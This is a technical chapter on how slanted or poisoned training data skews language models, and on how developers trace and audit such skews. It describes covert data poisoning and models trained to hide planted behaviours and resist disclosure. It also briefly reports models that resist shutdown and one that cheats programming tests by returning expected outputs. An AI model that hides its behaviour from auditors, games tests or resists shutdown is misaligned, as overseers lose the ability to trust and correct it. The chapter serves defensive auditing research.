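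Estimates for the whole web differ by more than their margins of error suggest. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on only about 9% of .com pages in early 2026, 5% of .org pages, and 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Pew used one of the same detectors, but only on English pages. Visokay and colleagues note that Pew reported the pages the detector flagged without correcting for errors. The true share is therefore less certain than the 24% figure suggests.

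With *m* at 0.24 and *a* at 1.1, about 2% of a skew would remain after three generations. This probably overstates how much of the skew comes back through the web, because many different models write web pages. If only a third of the AI text came from models with the skew, the effective *m* would be 0.08. However, how long a skew lasts depends on the share of AI text about that particular subject. If models wrote 80% of the pages comparing two obscure printers, a skew on that subject could last much longer than it would at the average share.

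### Why real training differs from a closed loop

Commercial developers usually train a new model on a mix of sources, including crawls from before chatbots existed, rather than only on text from the last model. Olmo 3's crawls ended in 2024, when models had written much less of the web than they have now. Old text slows this feedback loop, but it can't balance opinions about products or events that didn't exist when people wrote it.

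Filtering could change *m* in either direction. A developer who favours well-linked sites would collect less model text. But a quality classifier like Olmo 3's, which gives higher scores to text resembling chatbot conversations, could easily favour model-written pages. A developer could measure the effect by running an AI-text detector on the crawl before and after filtering.

The loop may also run at different speeds on different parts of the web. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on a mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text, the properties of one site's text rarely predicted changes in what the models wrote for another. Only three of the 21 statistically significant effects crossed between sites. They measured quality and variety in this test, so we don't yet know whether a political or commercial skew would also stay within one site.

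Post-training is closer to a closed loop than pretraining is, because a model often writes the training data. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to leave post-training mostly unaffected, since developers generally use newly generated data there. But when one teacher model writes all of a student's answers, as in Conmy's experiment, *m* equals 1 for that stage, and human web text can't dilute a skew that enters there.

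## Finding the skewed documents in the training data

New slanted text sustains a skew from one generation of models to the next, so the skew would fade if a developer could find and remove that text. Doing this before training takes the least work. After training, the model's answers show which subject to search for, but removing the cause may mean training the model again.

### Filtering Russian text by source and topic

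In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe an open model that the Latvian company Tilde trained on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages. They filtered the training data for Russian state propaganda in a way that, as far as they know, nobody had used before.

They first filtered pages in every language by web address, discarding those from sites on lists of known disinformation sources, including the Pravda network and the Russian outlets that the European Union has sanctioned. They regard leaving out the sanctioned sites as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

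The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, which is unsurprising if Russian state wording spreads to ordinary sites as Chinese state wording does. The developers therefore filtered it again, this time by topic. They sorted the documents into 200 groups using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by which words tend to occur together. They then deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. The final corpus held 77.5 billion Russian tokens, so the deleted documents contained roughly 4 billion tokens if they were of average length.

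This filter deletes documents by topic, regardless of what they say about it. It could delete a state outlet's report on a battle, an exiled journalist's report on the same battle and a historian's article about 1941. The result depends on the judgement of whoever chooses the topics, so a government could use the same method to delete its critics' writing.

Bergmanis and colleagues answer that Russian law had already made the Russian text one-sided. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and a law signed in December 2022 effectively bans any public statement on LGBT rights that departs from the state's position. Russian-language pages on these subjects therefore tend to present only the permitted view, while people writing in the corpus's other languages can disagree openly. The developers concede that strict filtering may deprive the model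 of some social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

The argument is strong for the war, because anyone can check what the law forbids without first deciding which articles are fair. It is weaker for history, because the law doesn't cover most of it. If a whole topic is deleted, the model may rely on what it learned about that topic in other languages, but there will be less other Russian text to offset any slanted pages that remain.

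Nobody has measured whether the filter worked. The developers could not afford to train a second model without it. They also didn't test for political bias, because suitable tests don't exist in most of the model's languages. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. A smaller experiment could help measure the filter's effect by training two copies of an existing model further on the Russian text, one with the deleted 5% and one without it, much as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese news.

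### Forecasting what a dataset will do

A topic filter works only if someone has already decided which topics are dangerous. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, instead tried to forecast what a dataset would do to a model before anyone trained on it. Their main test used datasets with a hidden preference and no visible mention of its subject, as in subliminal learning. The method has four steps:

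1. Run each training example through the existing model and record its internal state, the numbers it computes at each layer, at the example's last token.
2. Average these states over the whole dataset.
3. Ask the model a test question, such as its favourite animal, while adding a multiple of the average to its internal state.
4. Count how often it now gives the answer of interest. That share is the forecast.

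The average is meant to keep what the examples have in common, including a leaning too faint to notice in any one of them. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge found nothing suspicious in the same datasets. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the results were:

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
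| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the United Kingdom. The forecast for Reagan got the direction right, but the actual change was about seven times as large as predicted. An older 32-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up choosing pandas 63.4% of the time, compared with a forecast of 23.2%.

The forecast for the New York preference was in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also cut the preference, to 0.8%, so most of the fall seems to come from the extra training rather than the hidden bias. Adding an average to the model's internal state doesn't reproduce that effect of training.

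The forecast also depends on the strength, meaning how much of the average the tester adds. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. In a check on the Reagan data with only four examples, the forecast was 15.6% at a strength of 1, 17.6% at 2 and zero at 3. At strengths that high, the model's text tends to turn into nonsense. It isn't clear how a developer would choose the right strength without already knowing the outcome.

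Web text poses a bigger difficulty. Every example in these datasets was biased, and Wang and colleagues leave mixed datasets for later work. If one document in a thousand were slanted, it would contribute only a thousandth of the average, and the ordinary documents would probably outweigh it. The method also can't identify individual documents, and the tester has to know which question to ask. It is better suited to checking a batch of answers from a single teacher model, which might all share the same leaning. In that setting it needs fairly little computing, about 450 seconds for the panda data compared with 2,519 for training.

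### Reading a dataset for its side effects

A developer could also ask people to read the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested this on small datasets that look like ordinary post-training examples but change a model in unexpected ways. A model trained on one of them, a set of everyday questions and answers, responded to criticism by apologizing repeatedly.

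The team recruited 25 machine-learning researchers. Each read nine datasets of about 150 examples and guessed which of eight behaviours each dataset would produce. The readers saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. One of the nine datasets showed its behaviour openly, as an attention check. Four people failed that check, which left 21 readers and 168 guesses.

The readers were right in 63% of cases, while random guessing would have scored 50%. Random guessing would have scored that high because most datasets produced several of the eight behaviours and any of them counted as correct. When only the intended behaviour counted, the readers scored 21%, against 12.5% for random guessing. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some idea of when they were guessing.

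OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same datasets. That figure overstates its ability, because when it missed the intended behaviour it usually answered that the trained model would resist being shut down, and 67% of the datasets had that effect. Someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the human readers. On the stricter count the model scored 57%, still far above chance. Larger models were not always better at the task.

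A real auditor would have no list of eight options to choose from. When AI auditors had to name four possible side effects themselves, none of the four matched the actual side effect for 19% of the full collection of 6,575 datasets. But the team selected its datasets partly for being hard to predict, so side effects may be easier to predict from typical training data. Some of the side effects also disappeared when the team trained a model on the same data again.

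Slanted printer articles are easier to interpret than these datasets, because a reader can see which maker each one favours, but they are hard to find. If 0.1% of a corpus were slanted, a reader who sampled 150 documents would have about an 86% chance of seeing none. Covert material is even harder to find. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that covert bias survived every data-level filter they tried.

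### What an influence function calculates

Once a model shows a skew, a developer can start from a skewed answer and work backwards. The most direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again, see how the answer changed, and repeat this for every document in the corpus. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

influence of *z* on *z*′ = ∇L(*z*′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

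Here *z* is a training document and *z*′ is the answer under investigation, such as "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson". The other terms are:

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text.
- ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of that loss for the document. It lists, for every parameter in the model, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction.
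- ∇L(*z*′) is the same list for the answer. The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up, once H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the document's effect on parameters that the rest of the data hold firmly in place.

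A positive score means removing the document should make the answer less likely. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the estimated change in loss.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with a gradient of (1, 2) for the answer and (3, 1) for the document. Without the Hessian, the score would be 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If the loss has a curvature of 1 along the first parameter and 10 along the second, including the Hessian divides the second product by 10, and the score falls to 3 + 0.2 = 3.2.

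The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where no small change to the parameters would improve the model. Developers rarely train that far, and without such a minimum the inverse may not exist. Researchers therefore have to use approximations, which may not find the right documents.

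### A test with a known answer

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on answers whose source in the training data they knew. They removed all the sentences with a particular property from a training corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the other got wrong, because the removed sentences had presumably taught the full model those answers. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highest.

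The properties were four points of English grammar, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", and facts such as the capital of Poland. The models were GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To limit computation, the researchers scored a sample of about 5 million sentences instead of the whole corpus.

They compared three approximations. GradSim leaves out the Hessian, as in the sum that came to 5 above. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the gradients vary together. K-FAC replaces the Hessian with products of much smaller tables for each layer. As a baseline they used BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores two texts only on the words they share.

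The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. The best approximation reached 86% on sentences such as "there are few cars". The best results were at most 51% for negative words such as "anymore" and for the word order of certain questions, and 30% for "himself" and "herself". Keyword search found the right sentences for "himself" and "herself" every time and matched the best approximation on word order, but did worse than the best approximation on the other two grammar points and on facts. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was generally the weakest.

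Of these, facts are the most similar to a preference between companies, and the best results for facts were 35% for a general corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. An auditor investigating a skew towards HP might similarly get many sentences that mention HP but few that compare it with another company.

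Not all of these are errors. A sentence that mentions only Paris may still help a model learn about Paris and France, and "the boy hurt his knee" may help with "the boy hurt himself". Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the models must also have learned the facts from other text.

The researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the right answer minus their influence on a nearly identical wrong one. For some of the grammar points, ranking by influence on the right answer alone worked much less well. This comparison is useful for investigating skews, although outside a test an auditor often has no such pair. The name-swapping test for printers provides one by exchanging HP and Epson in the same sentence.

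The choice of method also affects which documents an auditor blames. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. The methods fell into four groups, based on gradients, internal states, text similarity and shared words. Methods from different groups agreed little, and methods within a group agreed only moderately on their full rankings. A document that several kinds of method rank highly is therefore a better suspect than one that a single method puts at the top.

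### Finding planted opinions

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, looked for examples they had planted to change a model's opinions, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues studied ordinary properties of text. They added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 good answers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the combined set. The model's answers on both subjects became clearly more negative.

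The f-INE method uses a statistical test to measure influence. At many points during training, it measures how closely the gradient of a batch of examples matches the gradient of a test question, once with the suspect example in the batch and once without. If the two sets of measurements are easy to tell apart, the example has a strong influence. LESS, the rival method, uses only the average match, so it can miss an example that matters a lot at a few points and hardly at all at others. One planted story with a mildly negative tone scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS.

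For Biden, f-INE placed over 60% of the planted instructions in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. A random ranking would have placed 20% there. f-INE's scores also varied less than LESS's when the researchers repeated the training.

This is real progress, but it would leave a reviewer with a lot of work. The top fifth of the data is about 220 of some 1,100 examples, and roughly 30 of those 220 were planted examples about Biden. A developer who deleted the whole fifth would lose about six other examples for each planted one about Biden, and would still leave nearly 20 of the Biden ones in the data. The planted examples also made up about 9% of the data, a far larger share than a campaign to spread slanted text is likely to reach in a web corpus.

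Other experiments are more encouraging when the planted material is blatant. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mixed overtly harmful examples into ordinary post-training data for three models. At most 3.5% of the ten examples that standard influence functions ranked highest were harmful. The researchers think this is because a single example's effect spreads thinly over billions of parameters. Their own method compares the model's internal states and how those states would need to change, and over 99% of its top ten were harmful. A model's internal states probably separate harmful requests from harmless ones quite sharply, but they may not separate a slanted printer review from a fair one.

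### Why a diffuse skew is the hard case

Suppose 10,000 slanted articles together raise a model's preference for HP by 10 percentage points. If they contribute equally, each accounts for 0.001 points, so a tester could not detect the effect of removing any one of them.

Training is also partly random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that training twice on the same data generally gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples differ. They argue that researchers should measure how a document changes the whole range of models that training could produce. Measuring this for single documents takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models to measure the effect of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024 text sequences.

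The sample-size formula for prompts also works for training runs. Suppose the preference for HP typically varies by one point from run to run, and a tester compares runs with and without some of the articles. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points, the tester needs about 7.84 × 2 / *d*² runs of each kind. The table assumes that the articles came from 50 sites in equal numbers over five years.

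| Articles removed | Expected change | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| One article | 0.001 points | 15.7 million |
| One site (200 articles) | 0.2 points | 392 |
| One year (2,000 articles) | 2 points | 4 |
| The whole campaign (10,000 articles) | 10 points | 1 |

The one-point variation is only an illustration, and a tester would need several runs to measure the real figure. *LoRIF* gave both sides of the comparison the same starting parameters and order of examples, which reduces the noise. The noise would have to shrink enormously before a tester could detect the effect of a single article.

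Influence functions avoid the retraining, but their estimates would have to be accurate to a tiny fraction of a point, and they often miss even blatant planted examples. They would also give high scores to honest reviews that prefer HP, because an honest review and a commissioned one with the same wording have the same gradient. At best, the method shows which documents push the model towards HP, but not whether those documents belong to a campaign.

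### Scoring documents in groups

Judging by the table, it is better to score documents in groups. A campaign's articles may share a website or an owner, or may have first appeared around the same time, and their combined effect is much easier to detect than any one article's.

Two recent methods already score whole sources. *TiKMiX* (2025) calculates one influence score for an entire domain of training data, because scoring every document takes too much computation in pretraining. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation and averages the scores of up to five representative documents from each source. That may be enough to judge a source's general value, but a sample of five could easily miss the slanted articles on a site that slants one in fifty. The researchers treat influence as a complement to removing a source and retraining a small model.

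Adding up individual scores can also mislead. If 1,000 nearly identical articles teach a model the same claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because 999 remain. The individual scores are therefore tiny, and their sum can fall well short of what would happen if all 1,000 disappeared. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this by adding a term for every pair of documents:

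effect of removing a group ≈ sum of individual influences + correction for each pair

The correction is positive when two documents push the model in similar directions and negative when they push in opposite ones. In six tests, the corrected scores matched the results of retraining much better than the plain sum did. These tests used small classifiers, so it is not yet known how well the correction works on a language model's pretraining data. It is still well suited to detecting a campaign, because a campaign's documents all push the model the same way.

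Grouping helps only if the groups match the campaign, because a poorly chosen group would mix a few slanted articles with many fair ones and hide the effect again. Grouping by site would work for the Pravda network but not for comments scattered over thousands of unrelated pages. For those, a developer could group text by when it first appeared, using the comparison of old and new crawls that Graf and colleagues proposed. Where the original wording is known, as it was for the Chinese scripts in CulturaX, text matching can identify the group.

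A high score for a group of documents only suggests where to look. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes three steps: using scores to find a candidate source, reading the documents to form an idea of what about them matters, and changing the data and training again to test that idea. With the skewed printer articles, a developer might find that a group of trade magazines scores highly, notice that they all praise HP, and then train two small models, one with the magazines and one without. If both models showed the same preference, the magazines would probably not be the cause. Even if the preferences differed, the result would apply only to that model and that mix of data, so the developer couldn't assume the same effect in a much larger model.

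### Who has the documents

All these methods need the training text, and most also need access to the model's internal workings. For commercial models, only the developer normally has both. Outsiders can study open models with public corpora, or train their own small models on public crawls and see what happens when they leave out a suspicious source. Such an experiment can show that the source can cause a skew, but not that it caused the skew in a particular commercial chatbot.

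Even the developer may lack the records needed for this search. To group documents by source and date, it must have saved each document's address and first crawl date before deduplication. If a model rewrote the pages before training, the developer also needs a record linking each rewritten page to its original. If the skew came through a teacher model, the developer can trace it to the teacher's synthetic answers, but the documents that skewed the teacher may be in another company's corpus, which the student's developer cannot search.

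## Finding the skew in the finished model

An auditor who can't see the training documents can still test the finished model by asking it questions. Developers do this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, but a model can learn a skew and still score well on them. To find the skew, the auditor needs questions designed to reveal it and something to compare the answers with.

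### Why benchmarks miss a skew

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* of models they had trained on medical misinformation. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 medical topics, had GPT-3.5 write false articles about them, and added these to The Pile, a public training corpus. They then reduced the share of false articles step by step. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts still rose by 4.8%. Yet the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks.

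A skewed model can still score well on a benchmark because the benchmark covers a whole field and the skew may affect only a small part of it. If 5 of 1,000 questions concern vaccines and the model gets all five wrong, its score falls by at most half a percentage point. A commercial preference might not lower the score at all, since no benchmark has a correct answer to whether HP or Epson makes better printers.

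Alber and colleagues therefore checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of verified medical relationships. Their software picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed relationship. NYU Langone, where the team works, says the software screens answers in nearly real time. The software caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about 19% of its warnings were false alarms. This is a good defence where such a database exists, but it only tests factual claims and so doesn't check the model's preferences.

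Later experiments have mostly confirmed the problem with benchmarks. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that discouraged vaccination. It then recommended vaccines in 20.4% of cases, compared with 99.5% after training on clean answers, but its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was only three points lower. Two of the nine benchmark comparisons show drops of 3.7 and 6.5 points, more than sampling error would easily explain, although the researchers describe the results as similar throughout. A developer who also had a version trained on clean answers might have noticed the
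difference, but the poisoned model's scores would have looked ordinary on their own.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared a model trained on false statements about capital cities with one trained on true statements in the same format. The model trained on false statements scored 0.31 points lower on MMLU, a difference well within the noise. Both models scored more than four points below the original, so most of the drop came from the extra training. An auditor who compared only the original and the model trained on false statements would have blamed the drop on the false statements.

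Testers can miss the effect even when they ask directly about the poisoned subject. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The trained models produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Some answers repeated the claim about arrests without the false number, so checking only for the number would have missed them.

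### Sending an agent to investigate

An investigator can follow up on a model's odd answers, which a benchmark with fixed questions doesn't allow. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent does this in *AuditBench*. They modified Llama 3.3 70B to make 56 models with hidden behaviours for the agent to investigate. The 14 behaviours included flattering users, criticising proposed AI regulation and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

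The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing an AI system that behaved that way. Many of these models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. In the milder version, they trained the models on answers with the disclosures removed. In the tougher version, they also penalised disclosures.

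The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, wrote up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. In addition to ordinary chat, the agent had one of the tools below, among others:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
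| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, compared with 22.2% on models that learned from transcripts and had the tougher training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

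The better result for documents may not apply to slow skewing, even though slow skewing also works through documents. The documents behind that result described the model's own behaviour, so a model could reveal that behaviour simply by continuing a piece of text. An article praising HP printers doesn't describe what an AI system will recommend.

### Why a useful tool may not help the investigator

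Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the trouble was that the agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. The helper model helped so much because it wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, which the agent rarely did itself.

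Other tools distracted the agent. With Petri's reports, its success at finding models that agreed with users' mistakes rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but its success with models that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. The agent asked only about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of the runs it used those questions to follow Petri's leads. Pushing a model towards honesty caused a similar problem, because its answers often described faults it didn't have.

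The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. A tool that splits a model's internal state into recognisable concepts found concepts related to programming contest formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Checking such a clue against a known answer is much easier than working out the answer from the clue. A developer choosing an auditing tool should therefore test whether investigators who use it reach the right conclusion, not only whether its output contains relevant evidence.

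### A skew that nobody has named

Finding the planted behaviours in AuditBench is probably easier than finding a slow skew. The agent was told that a behaviour had been planted, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour instilled by narrow training may leave clearer traces in a model than one that developed more diffusely.

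A single conversation can reveal that a model flatters everybody, but a preference for one printer maker over another shows up only across many answers, and only if the investigator thinks to ask about printers.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) tested preferences closer to this. They gave a small Llama model a preference for either owls or Fanta that showed up only when someone asked about animals or drinks. AuditBench's agent found the preference in 13% of sessions for owls and 17% for Fanta. Petri, instructed to look for such biases, found it in 37% and 33%.

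These preferences were narrow but strong. In one version, the model mentioned owls in 94% of its answers to questions about animal preferences, yet Petri detected the bias in only 20% of sessions. A ten-point bias towards one printer maker would presumably be much harder to detect.

To make a preference more visible, Talaei and colleagues attached a very small set of adjustable numbers to the original base model and trained it to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly learned the strongest consistent one. The base model with this add-on then brought up owls or Fanta in conversations about other things. Petri's success rate rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta, and the AuditBench agent's rose to 30% for owls and 67% for Fanta.

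This is a promising way to find a preference without guessing its subject, but it may not suit slow skewing. Talaei and colleagues expect it to work less well on poisoned data, which may change a model in many small ways, and they concede that some biases will be too faint to amplify. More basically, the method amplifies differences from the base model, so it would not amplify a skew that the base model had already picked up from web text.

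### Comparing hidden states with a reference model

A reference model can also help an auditor who already has a subject in mind. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal, or hidden, states of two models as they process the same sentences. Training can rearrange the numbers in these states so much that they can't be compared directly between the two models.

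The researchers get around this by describing each sentence through its similarity to 1,000 fixed "anchor" sentences. Both models read the same anchors, so the first number in each description always means similarity to the first anchor, the second number similarity to the second, and so on. They then measure how far sentences about a social group lie from positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", and from negative ones:

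*B* = average distance to negative sentences − average distance to positive sentences

Δ*B* = *B* in the audited model − *B* in the reference model

Suppose that sentences about a group are at a distance of 2.3 from the negative sentences and 2.0 from the positive ones in the reference model, so *B* is 0.3. If the distances in the audited model are 2.1 and 2.2, *B* is −0.1 and Δ*B* is −0.4. The negative sign means the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

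To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmful and harmless examples and blended the resulting models in different proportions. In 15 of 18 settings, Δ*B* tracked the change in bias measured by ordinary benchmarks of the models' answers. When used to pick out versions whose bias had increased, it ranked a more biased version above a less biased one 65% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were weakest for Gemma, the smallest of the three models.

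An audit took about three minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the benchmarks. It requires the hidden states of both models, so outsiders can't use it on a chatbot that a company offers only as a service. It is also better at showing that bias has increased than at showing by how much. In another test on Llama models, the measure jumped once 10% of the training examples were harmful and then changed little as the proportion rose.

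If the reference model has the same skew, the subtraction cancels it out. When *B* is −0.1 in both models, Δ*B* is zero, however unfair a score of −0.1 may be. Jeliński and colleagues therefore say that the method does not certify either model as unbiased. Cross-language audits likewise miss a skew that is the same in both languages.

To detect slow skewing, an auditor could use an older base model as the reference. A skew from newer crawls would appear between one base model and the next, but Jeliński and colleagues compared only models that shared a base, and nobody has shown that their measure works across different ones. They also tested social groups, not brands. Comparing the two models' answers is less elegant but works for any pair of models, as long as the auditor can tell a skew from ordinary drift.

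### How much irrelevant answers move

Drift can be as large as the effect an auditor is looking for. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested whether post-training made models more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs, such as line cooks, than of executives or accountants. It asked models whether claims on social media were true, and attached an invented profile of the poster to each claim.

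The researchers found the effect in two of the models they tested, both post-trained with much the same open recipe, but it was less than one percentage point. It did not appear in Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model or in any of seven commercial models. The researchers searched the 866,138 conversations in the fine-tuning data and found no single source for the effect, so the cause is probably spread over many examples.

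The profiles also contained details that can't affect whether a claim is true, such as a favourite colour, star sign, season or pet. In their earlier tests, AlDahoul and Zaki found that training changed the models' reactions to a favourite-colour emoji as much as their reactions to the person's job. A researcher who had measured only the job effect could easily have mistaken general drift for class bias.

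Their remedy is to measure the drift on the irrelevant details and widen the margin of error to match:

drift² = average of (change on an irrelevant detail)² − average of (its sampling error)²

adjusted interval = measured change ± 1.96 × √(sampling error² + drift²)

If the first line is negative, the drift counts as zero. Suppose a model's preference for HP rises by 3 points, with a sampling error of 1 point. The usual interval runs from about 1 to 5 points, so the rise looks real. If irrelevant preferences typically drift by 1.5 points, the adjusted interval runs from −0.5 to 6.5, and the rise could be drift. In the fact-checking study, the job effect passed this stricter test in both models, though only narrowly in one.

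AlDahoul and Zaki also checked that each model could do the task. A usable model had to treat people as less credible when their profile mentioned two earlier false posts. Five of the 11 models failed this or another basic check, and some of those had still produced plausible-looking effects.

### Setting up a monitoring routine

An auditor can combine these methods to watch one subject over many releases. For printers, the auditor would write a fixed set of questions comparing HP with Epson and ask each one twice, with the names swapped, so that a habit of choosing the first name cancels out. The auditor would compare every release with an old model whose weights they have saved. As controls, they would ask about two printers that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the box. A few more questions would describe one printer as constantly breaking down, to check that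 the model responds to evidence.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing a model with itself, because any difference that appears is noise. Kaplan also counts six paraphrases of a question as one question when calculating the margin of error, and reports each subject separately because an overall average missed changes concentrated in a few areas.

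The auditor should run the questions with the model's step-by-step reasoning both on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's behaviour barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, it changed steadily as the harmful share rose.

To combine the results from successive releases, the auditor can use a cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses it on text because it reacts to a sustained shift more than to a passing spike. After each release, the auditor calculates

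new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + *x* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*. Here *x* is how many more percentage points the new release favours HP than the reference model does, and *k* is a small allowance that stops ordinary noise from building up. A second sum watches for a shift towards Epson.

Suppose about 1,700 independent questions per release give a sampling error of 1.2 points, and the controls show drift of 1.6 points. The typical combined noise is then √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2 points. A common choice is to set *k* at half the noise and *h* at four times it, which here means 1 point and 8 points.

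### When the alarm sounds

The scores below are invented for illustration. A lasting skew of about three points begins with release 5.

| Release | Shift towards HP since the reference (*x*) | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 + 2 − 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +3 | 1 + 3 − 1 | 3 |
| 3 | +2 | 3 + 2 − 1 | 4 |
| 4 | −3 | 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +3 | 0 + 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 6 | +4 | 2 + 4 − 1 | 5 |
| 7 | +2 | 5 + 2 − 1 | 6 |
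| 8 | +4 | 6 + 4 − 1 | 9: alarm |

The alarm sounds at release 8, although no single score is remarkable. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) gives a standard approximation for the false alarm rate, which with these settings is about one in 340 releases for each sum. A separate test of each release, with the same false alarm rate, would need a score of about 5.5 points to raise an alarm, and the highest in the table is 4.

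The fixed reference also matters, because if the auditor had compared each release with the one before, using the same *k* and *h*, the sum would never have risen above 5. Without the controls, the auditor would have estimated the noise at 1.2 points, set *k* at 0.6 and *h* at 4.8, and had a false alarm at release 3, before the skew began.

The test is quicker when a skew keeps growing. If a campaign adds one point with every release and there is no noise, the sums are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, so the alarm sounds at the fifth release. But a skew that stays at one point equals the allowance, and by the same approximation the alarm would take about 27 releases on average. An auditor watching 1,000 subjects for shifts in one direction can expect about three false alarms per release.

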